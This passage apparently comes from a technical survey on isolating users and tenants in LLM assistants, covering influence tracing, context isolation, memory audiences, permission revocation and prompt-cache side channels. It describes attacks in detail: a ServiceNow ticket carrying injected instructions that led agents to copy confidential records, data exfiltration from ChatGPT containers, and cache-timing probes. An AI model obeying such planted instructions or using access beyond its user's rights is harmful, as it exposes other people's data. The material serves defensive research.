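Shim and colleagues criticise FIDES because, they say, the language model enforces all of its policies. According to Costa and colleagues, however, software checks the labels before each tool call, and the model cannot skip the check. Shim and colleagues did not test FIDES, so their results do not show which of the two works better against these attacks.

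### How well software can trace influence

If software could identify exactly which texts affected an action, influence rules would block far less legitimate work. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, present the most direct attempt. Their program, NeuroTaint, examines the log of an agent's run and looks for three kinds of influence:

- Content from a source reappears in an action, perhaps as a paraphrase. NeuroTaint compares both wording and meaning.
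- A source changes which action the agent takes without leaving any of its words there. NeuroTaint replaces the source with neutral text and tests whether the agent would still have acted.
- An agent stores text in memory and uses it in a later session. NeuroTaint saves the text's origin along with it.

The researchers tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, their own set of 400 scenarios built on 20 agent frameworks. It had a precision of 0.921 (about 92 per cent of the influences it reported were real) and a recall of 0.935 (it found about 94 per cent of the real ones). Its F<sub>1</sub> score was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for FIDES.

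The comparison favours NeuroTaint because Cai and colleagues built the benchmark around the kinds of influence NeuroTaint looks for. They also tested FIDES as a detector, although Costa and colleagues designed it to block actions. In one scenario, a poisoned search result makes an agent send data to an attacker, and Cai and colleagues count this as a case FIDES misses. But in Costa and colleagues' design, reading the search result would make the whole conversation untrusted, and the policy would block the outgoing call without tracing its cause.

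For enforcement, a missed influence is usually worse than a false alarm. If a system based its permission checks on NeuroTaint's findings, and NeuroTaint's recall stayed at 0.935, the system would miss about 65 of every 1,000 real influences. An attacker would try to produce those cases deliberately. Replacing sources one at a time can also miss real influences. If two independent documents contain the same instruction, the agent may still act when either is replaced, so neither appears to have had an effect. NeuroTaint runs after the agent has acted, so it helps an investigator explain an action but does not stop it.

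Evidence that something influenced an action also doesn't show that the action was justified. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* that a false memory can cause an action without supporting it. An investigator may find that the contractor's document led to a new delivery date and still not know whether the date is right.

### Incomplete provenance

Conflux refuses an action if any text in the window has an unknown author. This is safe, but it would often block the assistant at a company with years of unsigned files. A less drastic option is to count everyone who could have written each text, such as all the people who can edit a shared page.

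Buckley and Schroeder de Witt compared three ways to record authors in 351 symbolic cases, without using a language model. The task could be done securely in 208 of the cases, and 48 were open to an unauthorised action.

| People the software counted | Average number | Secure tasks refused | Vulnerable cases not stopped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the person making the request | 1.00 | 0 of 208 | 48 of 48 |
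| Everyone who might have contributed | 8.62 | 35 of 208 | 0 of 48 |
| Everyone who did contribute, from authenticated records | 3.08 | 0 of 208 | 0 of 48 |

In these cases, the software refused 17 per cent of the secure tasks because authorship was uncertain. With accurate records, it made neither kind of error. The exact rates are weak evidence about real offices, where people's permissions and the mix of tasks would differ.

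A missing name that nobody notices is a more serious problem. Conflux checks the incomplete list and finds nothing wrong with it, so the theorem gives no protection. A name can go missing when an agent saves information to memory. In one TaintBench scenario, an agent saves a confidential forecast and uses it in a report three days later. If the software stored the forecast without its label, the later session has no record of where it came from.

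An attacker can influence an action without writing any text. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt describe a compromised gateway that forwards one person's message but holds back a conflicting message from someone else. A similar gateway in the project channel could deliver the finance lead's request to email the ledger but suppress the correction she sends a minute later. Every word that reached the model would be hers, and a digital signature on the request would be valid. The influence set would contain only her name, although the gateway's operator had decided the outcome.

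The records also need protection, since someone who can edit them can remove a name. Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works on tracing what agents do and found that few reported a way to detect changes to the records.

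## Separate contexts and shared memory

Under Conflux's rule, the assistant loses permissions as it reads, because everyone's text goes into the same window. Giving each principal or application its own window avoids much of this loss. Software called a mediator controls what may pass between windows. Among the designs discussed here, this is the closest equivalent to process isolation. It needs no special attention mask or training, because text that never enters a window cannot affect what the model writes there.

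In the project channel, one context could hold the ledger and another the contractor's document. A hidden instruction in the document could not reach the ledger's context unless the mediator passed it on. But the finance lead still wants a summary of the document, and the engineer still wants the delivery date changed in a shared record, so some information has to pass between contexts.

### One context per application

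*IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) separates the applications that outside developers connect to one person's assistant, such as an email service and a cloud drive. In an ordinary assistant, the descriptions of all these apps and the data they return share one context window, so a malicious ride-hailing app could instruct the model to inflate a competitor's fares.

IsolateGPT runs each app in a "spoke", a separate process with its own copy of the model and its own memory. A central "hub" receives the user's requests, keeps the overall history and carries messages between spokes. Suppose the user asks the assistant to email a report that is stored in the cloud drive:

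1. A model in the hub, called the planner, chooses the email app for the task and notes that the drive may have to help.
2. The hub starts the email spoke and, with the user's permission, gives it the request and the data it needs.
3. The email spoke cannot contact the drive directly, so it asks the hub for a file-retrieval function. The hub returns the format that the request and the reply must follow.
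4. The email spoke sends its request through the hub to the drive spoke, and the file comes back the same way.
5. The email spoke prepares the message, and the user approves it before it goes out.

Ordinary code, not a language model, handles every exchange between hub and spokes, so the wording of an email cannot make it skip a step. The code drops any message in the wrong format. It can check a date or a whole number automatically, but free text might carry an instruction from one spoke to the next, so the user has to review it or grant standing permission. The hub also compares each request with its original plan. If the user only wanted a summary of the latest email and the email spoke requests a file of social security numbers, the permission dialog warns that the request is unexpected.

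In slides on *IsolateGPT*, Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2025) report how often attacks succeeded on an extended version of InjecAgent, a benchmark of hidden instructions.

| Aim of the attack | Unprotected system | IsolateGPT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take control of another tool | 23.2% | 0 to 5.6% |
| Steal data from another tool | 34.4% | 0 to 15.2% |
| Steal data from the system | 3.2% | 0 to 2.0% |

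IsolateGPT issued a warning for every potential attack, so the higher figures presumably apply when users approve some requests despite the warning. The design also isn't meant to stop attacks within one app, so a malicious email can still take over the email spoke and misuse any function the spoke can perform on its own.

IsolateGPT's extra steps added less than 30 per cent to the response time for 75.73 per cent of the test queries, and the delay grew with the number of tools. Wu and colleagues found that IsolateGPT completed tasks about as well as the unprotected system. But Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared it with their own design in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* and found that IsolateGPT's task success fell by up to 34 per cent, and that it raised false alarms in up to 20 per cent of tasks that used several tools.

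Ji and colleagues also found a way around the isolation. When a plan has several steps, the hub starts an extra spoke, with no app of its own, to handle the intermediate results. In their smart-home test, the owner asked the assistant to read a message and then give a new guest access to the house. The message contained an instruction to open the front door. The instruction entered the extra spoke's context, and that spoke opened the door without a warning. Any task that combines results from several contexts needs a context that holds them all, and the original problem recurs there.

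IsolateGPT also assumes a single user, who can approve any exchange because all the data belongs to them. If the project channel gave each person a spoke, the finance lead would have to approve any message containing the margin, even when the engineer asked the question.

### One context per user

Ji and colleagues do consider several users in their own system, SEAgent. Their main example is a home whose owner and guests give instructions to the same assistant. They combined the owner's request to read guests' messages with a guest's command to open the front door, and gave the text to a model trained with SecAlign. The attack still worked well enough to be practical. SEAgent prevents this by keeping a separate history and record of requests for each user.

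During each round, from a user's request to the final answer, SEAgent's software builds a graph called the System View. Its nodes are the user, the agents, the tools and the databases, and each arrow represents a transfer of information. Before a tool runs, the software checks the paths in the graph against a set of policies. One policy blocks an action with serious effects if a path leads to it from an outside source with unverified content. This is a coarse form of flow labeling, since the labels attach to whole tools instead of individual pieces of data.

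At the end of the round, SEAgent clears both the graph and the agent's context. Clearing only the graph would be dangerous, because an instruction from a web page, such as "grant location access on next request", could stay in the context with no record of its origin. Keeping both would cause false alarms, because an old web search would seem connected to every later request.

SEAgent's memory is a dictionary of past requests and tool results that records where each came from. A separate model selects the entries relevant to the next request but is not allowed to rewrite them. The software then restores those entries to the context and their origins to the graph.

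If the users' contexts were completely independent, the guest would not interfere with the owner in Goguen and Meseguer's sense, meaning that deleting the guest's commands from the history would not change what the owner sees. Suppose the guest leaves a message, and the owner then asks the assistant to read new messages. The owner sees the guest's message, but would see an empty list if the guest's command were deleted, so non-interference fails. This failure is unavoidable because a tool for leaving messages is meant to let one user affect what another sees.

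SEAgent can still control which actions a message leads to. If the operator has marked the message tool as an outside source with unverified content, the policy stops a guest's message from leading to a command that opens the door. The same policy would also block a legitimate request from the owner, such as "Grant access to my daughter, her ID is available in the recent message," unless the operator changed the policy to ask the owner for confirmation.

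Ji and colleagues used that request to attack CaMeL. The attacker added text to the message that falsely gave a different ID for the guest. CaMeL followed its plan exactly, reading the message and then granting access, but it granted access to the attacker.

SEAgent labels tools, agents and databases, not people. The daughter's message and a stranger's message arrive through the same tool and get the same label, so a policy based on them cannot accept one and refuse the other. SEAgent's user isolation therefore stops users from influencing each other through a common context, but not through the tools they share. Ji and colleagues report that no attack succeeded on their benchmarks, but the policies they tested cover hidden instructions, poisoned databases and rogue agents. SEAgent relies on separate contexts to stop attacks by a malicious user.

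### Shared, isolated and mediated contexts compared

*ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compares three arrangements for an assistant that serves several authenticated people: a shared context, an isolated context for each person, and a mediated arrangement in which a policy determines which information and which permission changes the model sees for each person.

The test had 48 episodes for each of four models, grouped into 24 counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of the same situation that differ in a relevant detail. Twelve pairs tested whether forbidden information entered the model's context and whether people could still complete the tasks they had permission for. The other 12 tested whether the assistant acted correctly after permissions changed. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

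| Model | Context privacy: shared → mediated | Permitted tasks: shared → mediated | Permission changes: isolated → mediated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.6 | 0.125 → 1 | 0.875 → 0.833 | 0.500 → 1 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 0.542 → 1 | 0.458 → 0.875 | 0.458 → 0.458 |
| Ministral 3 | 0.583 → 1 | 0.417 → 0.417 | 0.167 → 0.583 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.542 → 1 | 0.458 → 0.042 | 0 → 0.125 |

Mediation kept out all the forbidden information for every model, but its other effects varied. Mistral Small 4 completed far more permitted tasks, while Gemma 4 completed almost none. Each score is based on only 12 pairs, so several of these differences could be due to chance. Five of the 12 comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and none of those five was for Gemma. The experiment is too small to justify recommending one arrangement for all models.

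Its most useful finding is that checking only a model's answers can miss failures of isolation. The researchers put a marker, an artificial string that software can search for, in the forbidden information. No model copied a forbidden marker into an answer in the shared or mediated conditions, so a check of the answers alone would have given both conditions a perfect score. Yet Qwen3.6's privacy score of 0.125 in the shared condition means that forbidden information had entered its context in 21 of 24 episodes.

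An answer that omits the margin therefore does not show that the contexts were isolated. The model may still have the margin in its window and reveal it in response to a different question. Choi and colleagues instead inspected the list of messages that the software sent to the model before each call. A company can do the same with its own assistant, and the result doesn't depend on what the model reveals in its answers.

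The last column of the table shows a drawback of isolation. Suppose the company withdraws the engineer's permission to run builds and announces it in a conversation she is not part of. Her isolated context still contains the old permission, so the assistant may go on starting builds for her. It may also refuse a request because news of a new permission never reached her context. A mediator can forward such announcements, but the model still has to apply them, and Mistral Small 4 did no better with mediation than without it.

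A system is safer if it checks the current permission outside the model at the moment of action. Choi and colleagues ran Qwen3.6 for 128 episodes with nothing outside the model enforcing permissions, and it made eight unauthorised attempts, all of which took effect. In another 128 episodes with an outside check, the model again made eight unauthorised attempts, but the check blocked all eight.

### Leaks in messages between agents

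When contexts are separate, sensitive information travels in the messages between them. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a healthcare workflow in which a scheduling agent sent the user a harmless appointment confirmation, but included the patient's complete medical record in its message to a second agent that had to verify something.

One paper introduces 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work, in which a coordinating agent assigns tasks to a worker. Each scenario lists the private facts available and the few that the task requires. For example, a scheduler needs the patient's name and preferred times, but not the diagnosis. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, produced 4,979 valid runs.

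| Where the researchers looked | Leak rate |
| --- | --- |
| Final output of a single agent | 43.2% |
| Final output of several agents | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | 68.8% |
| Memory that the agents share | 46.7% |
| Any of the three places with several agents | 68.9% |

Dividing the work among agents reduced the private information leaked in final answers, but increased the amount leaked over the run as a whole. Checking only the final output would have missed the leaks in 41.7 per cent of runs.

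El Yagoubi and colleagues count every unnecessary private fact in a message between agents as a leak, even if both agents belong to the same company and no outsider reads the message. The 68.8 per cent therefore doesn't measure how often unauthorised people learned something. But in a system with one context per person, the agent that receives the message works for someone else, so the same unnecessary sharing could be a real breach. The models also date from 2024, and newer ones may share less.

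Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, considered who was allowed to receive each fact. They ran 485 scenarios with different numbers and arrangements of agents. With only the two original agents, there was nobody else to receive a fact. In larger arrangements, protected facts reached added agents with no right to them in up to 52.2 per cent of cases. No attacker was involved, since the agents forwarded what they had as part of the task. The overall share of runs with a leak hardly changed (60.6 to 62.8 per cent), so a test that didn't check recipients would have missed the spread to added agents.

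RECONS, the proposed remedy, scans each message for protected values, checks whether the recipient may have them, and disguises or removes only those that the recipient may not have. It cut unauthorised disclosure from 96.7 to 29.25 per cent and preserved 94.1 per cent of permitted disclosures. Removing every sensitive value cut unauthorised disclosure to a similar level, 28.3 per cent, but preserved only 20.5 per cent of permitted disclosures. Nearly all the remaining leaks under RECONS occurred because the scanner did not recognise the value. A mediator that reads messages for forbidden content can therefore block only what its detector recognises, and a detector would probably not recognise a revenue figure disguised as "7th May".

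### ServiceNow's cooperating agents

Messages can carry instructions as well as secrets. Companies use ServiceNow's software to manage support tickets and other records, and its Now Assist feature lets several specialised agents work on them. The Hacker News (2025) reported in November that Aaron Costello, then a researcher at the security company AppOmni, had found that a user with few rights could make a company's agents act against its interests.

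Costello created a user who could file tickets but not read anyone else's. In the description of a new ticket, this user instructed any agent that read it to copy the description of a specific ticket into the new one, and to find another agent to help if necessary. An administrator then started an agent to categorise tickets. This agent followed the instruction and recruited a second agent that could read and change records. The second agent copied the confidential description into the attacker's ticket, where the attacker could read it.

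The access control list blocked the attacker from opening the other ticket directly. The agents got past it because, by default, they ran with the rights of whoever had started the conversation, here the administrator. This is Hardy's confused deputy problem split across two agents. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout the test.

Giving each agent a narrow job did not help, because one agent could ask another to do what it could not do itself. By default, the platform grouped all agents on the same channel into a team and let them discover one another. A message between them passed on the attacker's request without identifying him as its author. If the message had included the ticket author's name, software could have checked whether he was allowed to read the other ticket and refused the request if he was not.

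ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation. AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* reports that ServiceNow also emailed customers about the risk but left the feature on by default. Costello recommends that a person approve any tool call that changes records or sends email, and that companies put agents in small teams with a single task each. AppOmni sells a product that monitors agents for such attacks, so it has an interest in publicising them, but ServiceNow did not deny that the agents behaved as Costello described.

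### Memory that outlives a conversation

Persistent memory can leak information between contexts that the software keeps separate. For example, the assistant might store a fact from the finance lead's private conversation on Monday and retrieve it in the channel on Thursday. SEAgent prevents this by giving every person a separate memory, but the assistant may then fail to recall information that people are entitled to. If Bob took part in a group conversation that settled a deadline, he should be able to ask the assistant about it privately later.

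Liu (2026), in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, keeps one memory for all conversations and labels each item with the people who were present when the assistant recorded it. The audience rule then applies to memory as it does to documents. Let *V* be the people who can see the current conversation, and let *S*(*m*) be the collection of audiences authorised for item *m*. The item may enter the context only if it is still valid and

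*V* ⊆ *A* for some audience *A* in *S*(*m*).

The words "for some audience" matter when the owner of the memory shares an item again. Suppose the finance lead discusses a cost estimate with the engineer and later permits the assistant to use it in conversations with the contractor. The estimate now has two audiences, one made up of the finance lead and the engineer, the other of the finance lead and the contractor. The assistant may recall the estimate with the engineer or with the contractor, but not when both are present, because neither audience includes both. Liu never merges audiences, so sharing an item with one more person does not allow the assistant to recall it before a group that nobody approved.

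The software admits only public items when it cannot identify everyone present, and it does not store a new fact when it cannot establish who heard it.

Liu tested the rule on 10,000 artificial conversation histories. No forbidden item entered any of 200,000 contexts, whereas retrieval that ignored audiences exposed forbidden items in 82 per cent of its contexts. The rule always keeps forbidden items out if the software identifies people correctly, so the test mainly confirms that the code applies the rule. Less predictably, the rule also made the assistant's search more useful. The search returned five items at a time, and the share of all relevant, permitted items that appeared among those five was 0.30 higher than without the rule, because forbidden items no longer took up places.

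Liu designed the system for a personal assistant whose owner may read everything. The project channel has no such person unless the finance lead may also read the others' private conversations with the assistant. Without an owner, two items recorded in different conversations might have no reader in common, and then nobody could see a summary of both.

As Liu describes Collaborative Memory, a 2025 system by Rezazadeh and colleagues, the operator configures a graph of which users and agents may access what, the graph can change over time, and each stored fragment has a record of its origin. This suits a company in which access depends on a person's role. An engineer who joins in June could use the project's memory from March, which Liu's rule would withhold without an explicit grant. However, someone has to keep the graph correct, while Liu's audiences come automatically from the list of people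 present.

### Revoking access after a summary

Revoking access is simple when a fact has its own record, because the software changes the list of readers and uses the new list for the next request. But assistants often condense old conversations into summaries to save space. If a summary draws on one conversation between the finance lead and the engineer and another between the finance lead and the contractor, only the finance lead was present for both, so Liu's system either restricts the summary to her or writes a separate one for each audience. If she gave other people access to the original items, that access does not carry over to the summary, because she might revoke it later and the summary would still exist.

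The same system treats a summary as valid only while all its sources are. If the finance lead withdraws a cost report, every summary that used the report becomes unavailable from the next model call, along with any summary of those summaries. This also removes harmless sentences, so the software would have to write a new summary from the remaining sources. The method works only if each summary has a complete list of its sources, so the system quarantines any summary without one.

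Revocation in this sense stops future use. It does not erase the stored text, interrupt a model call that has already begun, or recall an email that quoted the report.

Permissions are even harder to summarise, because two histories can lead to the same permissions today and different ones later. In an example from Choi and colleagues, an organisation lets Agent 1 export data, and Agent 1 passes that permission on to Agent 2. The summary "Agent 2 may export data" is true whether or not the organisation has also given Agent 2 permission directly. But when the organisation withdraws Agent 1's permission, Agent 2 keeps its own only if it has the direct grant.

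When two histories require different answers but produce the same summary, a model that sees only the summary cannot tell which answer is right. Choi and colleagues demonstrated this with GPT-5.6 on 32 pairs of histories. The model answered both versions correctly in 30 pairs when it had the full history, but in none when it had a 256-token extract, because the extracts were the same for both versions.

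They also calculated how much a summary of current permissions can leave out. Suppose an owner gives a permission to one person, who passes it to the next, and so on along a chain of *N* people. Anyone in the chain, including the owner, may also have given the permission directly to someone further along. There are *N*(*N* − 1)/2 possible extra grants of this kind, and none of them changes who has the permission now or who could have received it from whom. But each can matter later. If the organisation withdraws every other grant to a particular person, that person keeps the permission only if the extra grant exists. There are therefore at least

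2<sup>*N*(*N* − 1)/2</sup>

histories that look the same today and can require different decisions in future. For ten people that is 2<sup>45</sup>, or about 35 trillion.

A database can easily record which of these histories occurred, since this takes only 45 bits, but language models are much less reliable at keeping such records. In another test, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4 updated their own notes as permissions changed, then used them to answer 57 and 61 of 96 pairs correctly. With an exact list of grants, which would have fit in the space allowed for the notes, they answered 94 and 88 correctly.

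Four open-weight models did best when trusted software gave them a current permission decision along with the short extract. Each answered 15 or 16 of 16 pairs correctly, compared with at most two from the extract alone. An assistant can therefore keep a summary of the project in its memory, but it should look up permissions in the organisation's records each time it needs them.

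## What multi-tenant platforms share outside the context window

Even if the company in the example gives each person in the project channel a separate context and checks every permission outside the model, it still shares equipment with the platform's other tenants, the customers whose data the platform must keep apart. The platform may serve them all from the same search index, code servers, caches and model weights. Through these shared components, one tenant's data can enter another's context window, leave a window unnoticed, or affect how quickly another tenant gets a reply.

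### Retrieval from a common index

A platform can store many tenants' records in one database and mark each record with a tenant number. Every query must then include a condition that limits results to the requesting tenant's number. If a programmer leaves that condition out of one query, another tenant's record can enter the context window, and the model will treat it like any other search result.

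In January 2025, something like this appears to have happened to Sage Copilot, an assistant built into Sage's accounting software. Landymore, in *Accounting Firm's AI Caught Telling Customers About Each Others' Financial Records*, relays two accounts published by The Register. According to an unnamed source, a customer asked for a list of recent invoices and received data from other customers' accounts along with their own. Sage called this a "minor issue" that showed "unrelated business information to a very small number of customers", and said that "at no point were any invoices exposed." The accounts conflict on whether invoices were exposed, and Sage did not specify in its statement whose information the customers saw.

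Sage took the assistant offline for several hours. IsDown's *Outage in Sage* (2025), a copy of the company's status notice, dates the outage to 13 January and describes it as a problem that kept customers in the UK and Ireland from reaching Copilot. Only customers on certain plans had the assistant at the time. Two weeks later, the company announced a general release for March in *Sage Expands Access to Sage Copilot in the UK* (2025).

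Sage's statement gives no technical cause. A missing tenant condition, or a cache or stored memory that mixed up two accounts, would explain what the customer reported. The difficulty of controlling AI models, which Landymore partly blames for such incidents, matters here only if the model can choose which account to search, because it cannot reveal a record that the search software never returns. The safer design takes the tenant number from the login record and gives the model no way to change it.

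### A package service shared by code sandboxes

Assistants that write and run code usually run it in a container, a closed environment with its own files. ChatGPT uses separate containers for different accounts, and these containers cannot contact one another directly. Willison (2026), in *What we learned today about this ChatGPT “container” environment*, found that code inside a container had no general internet access but could install software packages through OpenAI's internal proxies.

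Check Point Research, part of a security company, found that containers from different accounts used the same package service, as TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* explains. Containers could attach data to the packages stored there, and any container could read what another had attached. The researchers compared this to a "shared clipboard".

An attacker also had to get an instruction into the victim's session. According to eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026), the victim could paste a malicious prompt, open a shared conversation that contained one, or use a custom GPT with the instruction hidden in its settings. When the victim next sent an ordinary message, ChatGPT answered it, carried out the attacker's hidden task and left the result in the package service. In Check Point's demonstration, the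 result was email data from the victim's connected Gmail account. The attacker could reach only what the session already had permission to read, so a session with no connected apps exposed little beyond the conversation.

OpenAI confirmed that it had decommissioned the package server involved, and the channel no longer worked when Check Point completed its report. This closed one route between accounts but did not solve prompt injection. In 2025, the security company Radware had demonstrated ShadowLeak, in which a hidden instruction in an email made ChatGPT's Deep Research agent send inbox data to the attacker's server. Blocking unknown internet addresses could stop that kind of transfer, but it would not have stopped the later attack that Check Point reported, in which the data travelled only through a service that the containers needed. A provider could let containers read packages without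 writing anything back, or give each account its own copy of the service.

### How response times reveal a cached prompt

With a prompt cache, the server can reuse the keys and values it has already computed for a prompt's opening text, or prefix. These depend only on the tokens up to each position, so they stay valid whatever text follows the prefix. If one token differs, the stored results from that token onward can't be reused. If a prompt has 4,096 tokens and the cache holds the first 3,891, the server has to process only the last 205, about 5 per cent, and the first token of the reply usually arrives sooner.

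A tenant who shares the cache can use this to test a guess by sending a prompt and measuring how long the first token takes. An unusually fast reply suggests that somebody recently sent a prompt with the same beginning. Timing is part of what a user observes, so the other tenant's request interferes in Goguen and Meseguer's sense, even though the cache does not put that tenant's text into the window or change the answer.

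Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, turned this into a statistical test of commercial services. One account, the "victim", sent a prompt made of random letters. Another account, the "attacker", sent a prompt with the same first 95 per cent and a different ending. For comparison, the researchers also timed completely new random prompts. They collected 250 times of each kind and calculated

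*D* = max<sub>t</sub> [*F*<sub>hit</sub>(*t*) − *F*<sub>miss</sub>(*t*)],

where *F*(*t*) is the share of replies that began within time *t*. If nothing is cached, the two distributions are the same and *D* should be small. The researchers reported caching only when a *D* as large as the one they observed would occur by chance less than once in 100 million tests.

In September and October 2024, Gu and colleagues found caching at 8 of 17 providers. At seven of those, unconnected accounts shared a cache for at least one model. OpenAI was among the seven because of an embedding model, which converts text into vectors for search. Its chat model shared a cache only within an organisation, as did Anthropic's. After Gu and colleagues informed the providers, at least five made changes, and OpenAI fixed the fault in its embedding model before the paper appeared.

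Checking whether a particular prompt is in the cache is much easier than recovering an unknown prompt from it. An attacker could try to recover a prompt one token at a time by testing every possible next token, but a single mistake ruins all the later guesses. With 95 per cent accuracy on each token and no way to correct mistakes, he would recover a 50-token passage in about 8 per cent of attempts. Gu and colleagues could not reliably detect even one additional cached token. Repeating a measurement didn't help much, because the first attempt put the attacker's own text in the cache.

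Laboratory attacks have done better. *Governing the KV Cache* (Addagada, 2026) cites three that succeeded up to 100 per cent of the time against unprotected installations of vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs for running models. Gu and colleagues had examined an early version of one of these attacks, by Song and colleagues, and considered it unlikely to threaten real services at the time. It ran without network delays, used knowledge of likely prompts, cleared the cache between measurements and needed over 200 measurements per token on average.

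They thought standard templates might be easier to attack. Suppose a contract begins with the client's name, followed by 3,000 tokens of clauses that everyone in the trade knows. An attacker can send the contract with one possible name after another. The whole contract matches the cached copy only when the name is right. A wrong name prevents everything after the first line from matching, so the difference in response time is much larger than one extra token would make.

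### One account for many customers

In 2024, according to Gu and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic documented caches shared within an organisation, while DeepSeek documented a separate cache for each user. By the time Fahey ran the tests reported in *CacheProbe* (2026), in November and December 2025, OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks all documented isolation between organisations.

An organisation here means the holder of an account with the provider. A software company that builds an assistant for 200 business customers may use one account for all of them, so the provider's rule would let all 200 share a cache. The rule may also be too broad within a single company, since the finance lead and the engineer belong to the same organisation but only one of them is allowed to see the ledger.

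Fahey tested OpenRouter, which combines many customers in this way. It passes its users' requests to different model providers and normally signs in to each provider with its own credentials. Fahey sent prompts from separate accounts, first directly to the providers and then through OpenRouter. He also tested OpenRouter's option for users to supply their own keys. He timed the replies and checked whether the provider reported how many tokens had come from the cache.

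| Route between two accounts | Groq | Fireworks | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Directly to the provider | No sharing detected | No sharing detected | No sharing detected |
| OpenRouter's own credentials | All requests with token counts showed a match | Clear difference in timing | 4.8% of requests showed a match |
| OpenRouter with users' own keys | No sharing detected | No sharing detected | No sharing detected |

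The result for OpenAI falls below the paper's threshold, which requires matches in more than half of requests. Fahey reasonably counts it anyway, because the prompts were random. Gu and colleagues calculate that the chance of two such prompts sharing even their first 15 tokens is less than 1 in 10<sup>25</sup>. But the low match rate would make a real attack through this route much less reliable on OpenAI's models than on Groq's.

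Response times alone would not have revealed the sharing at Groq. When one Groq account reused its own cached text directly, replies were slower on average than for new text, although the token counts confirmed that the cache was working. These counts help customers check their bills, but they also let an attacker detect cached text without measuring response times.

Fahey's experiments show that attackers could recognise a prompt they had guessed. He warns that they could also reconstruct other users' prompts, but he did not recover any unknown text. He tested one model per provider, and the services may have changed since. OpenRouter acknowledged his report and asked for access to his code, but did not respond to his invitation.

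### What separate caches cost

Giving every user a separate cache removes the timing signal between users. Gu and colleagues expected separate caches to keep much of the saving from caching, because different users seldom send the same long text. *Mirage* (2026) objects that separate caches lose the benefit of shared prefixes. Which view fits depends on how often users send the same long text, as a small calculation illustrates.

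Suppose an assistant has a 3,000-token system message, 200 users and a cache from which nothing expires. Each user turn adds 500 tokens, including the reply.

| Turns per user | Tokens to process, shared cache | Tokens to process, separate caches | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 103,000 | 700,000 | 580% |
| 20 | 2,003,000 | 2,600,000 | 30% |

The model has to process the system message once for each user's cache, which adds 597,000 tokens in both cases. This is a large increase for an assistant that answers single questions, but a moderate one for long conversations.

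A server can separate caches by adding a salt, a value that differs between tenants, to the keys it uses to look up stored text. It divides the prompt into blocks and calculates each lookup key from the previous key and the tokens in the current block:

*h*<sub>i</sub> = *H*(*h*<sub>i−1</sub>, *block*<sub>i</sub>), with *h*<sub>0</sub> = the tenant's salt.

If two tenants have different salts, identical prompts produce different keys from the first block on, and neither tenant can get a match from the other's text. Addagada calculates the salt from a secret and the principal's identity. He proposes adding it only where prompts begin to differ, so that users still share the common opening, and estimates that this keeps 93 per cent of the cache's benefit. The proposal assumes the common opening contains nothing private. If the opening includes a confidential system message, someone who guesses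 its text could still confirm that another tenant uses it.

*CacheSolidarity* (2026) attempts a compromise by recording an owner for each stored entry and isolating only the entries it flags as suspicious. Some leaks remain, and the paper concedes that preventing them would require flagging every entry, which amounts to a separate cache for every user. *Mirage* points out that selective designs also burden ordinary users of a flagged prefix, because it has to be processed again for them.

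Another option is to keep the shared cache and delay fast replies so that they take as long as uncached ones. Gu and colleagues note that users would lose the speed, while the provider would still save computing power. The provider would also have to hide the token counts and the price. Fahey reports that OpenAI charged 90 per cent less for cached input to its GPT-5 models, and an attacker could detect a match from a discount of that size as easily as from a fast reply.

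### Switching parts of the model on and off

Tenants usually share the model's weights too. This doesn't by itself pass messages between them, because answering a request leaves the weights unchanged. But a model fine-tuned on restricted documents may repeat them to anyone. Sharing weights also gives every user access to the same skills, and a platform may want to reserve some of those for certain users, such as a vetted security team, and withhold them from anonymous users.

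Huang and Singh (2026), in *Policy-Masked Private Experts*, propose a switch inside a mixture-of-experts model. Some layers of such a model contain many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token through the few it scores highest. Huang and Singh left the original model unchanged and added 16 private experts, trained to use software tools, to each of two layers. For each request, trusted software sets a permission value τ to 1 if the user may use the private experts and 0 otherwise. It then adds minus infinity to the router's scores for the group of experts that the request may not use, as an attention mask does to attention scores. If τ = 0, no private expert runs, whatever the prompt contains.

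This guarantee depends on the software that sets τ and applies the mask. Huang and Singh tested it with false claims of privilege, missing permission values and batches that mixed permitted and forbidden requests. No private expert ran in any of the 96 cases that should have been refused. They also tested a common alternative, a LoRA adapter (a small set of additional weights) that is switched on or off for each request. Parts of the adapter still ran 1,225 times when it should have been off. Their design also does not reuse a prompt cache across permission levels, because cached keys and values could carry the effects of the private experts into a forbidden request.

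Keeping the private experts from running does not guarantee that the rest of the model lacks the same skill. The benefit of having access also varied widely between tests:

| Test of tool use | Original model | With private experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks like the training examples | 56% | 61% |
| ToolFailBench | 50.7% | 72.0% |
| Tasks with complex constraints | 15.0% | 14.4% |

On the last test, permission to use the private experts was worth nothing, although the switch worked perfectly.

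In *Capability-Gated Language Models*, Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026) try to restrict skills the model already has. They approximate each of 84 matrices in the network by a product of two smaller ones, *W* ≈ *BA*, and give it ten levels. A lower level drops more components from the product, so the network can compute less. Each principal has a profile, a list of levels chosen to remove as much as possible of a forbidden subject and as little as possible of everything else.

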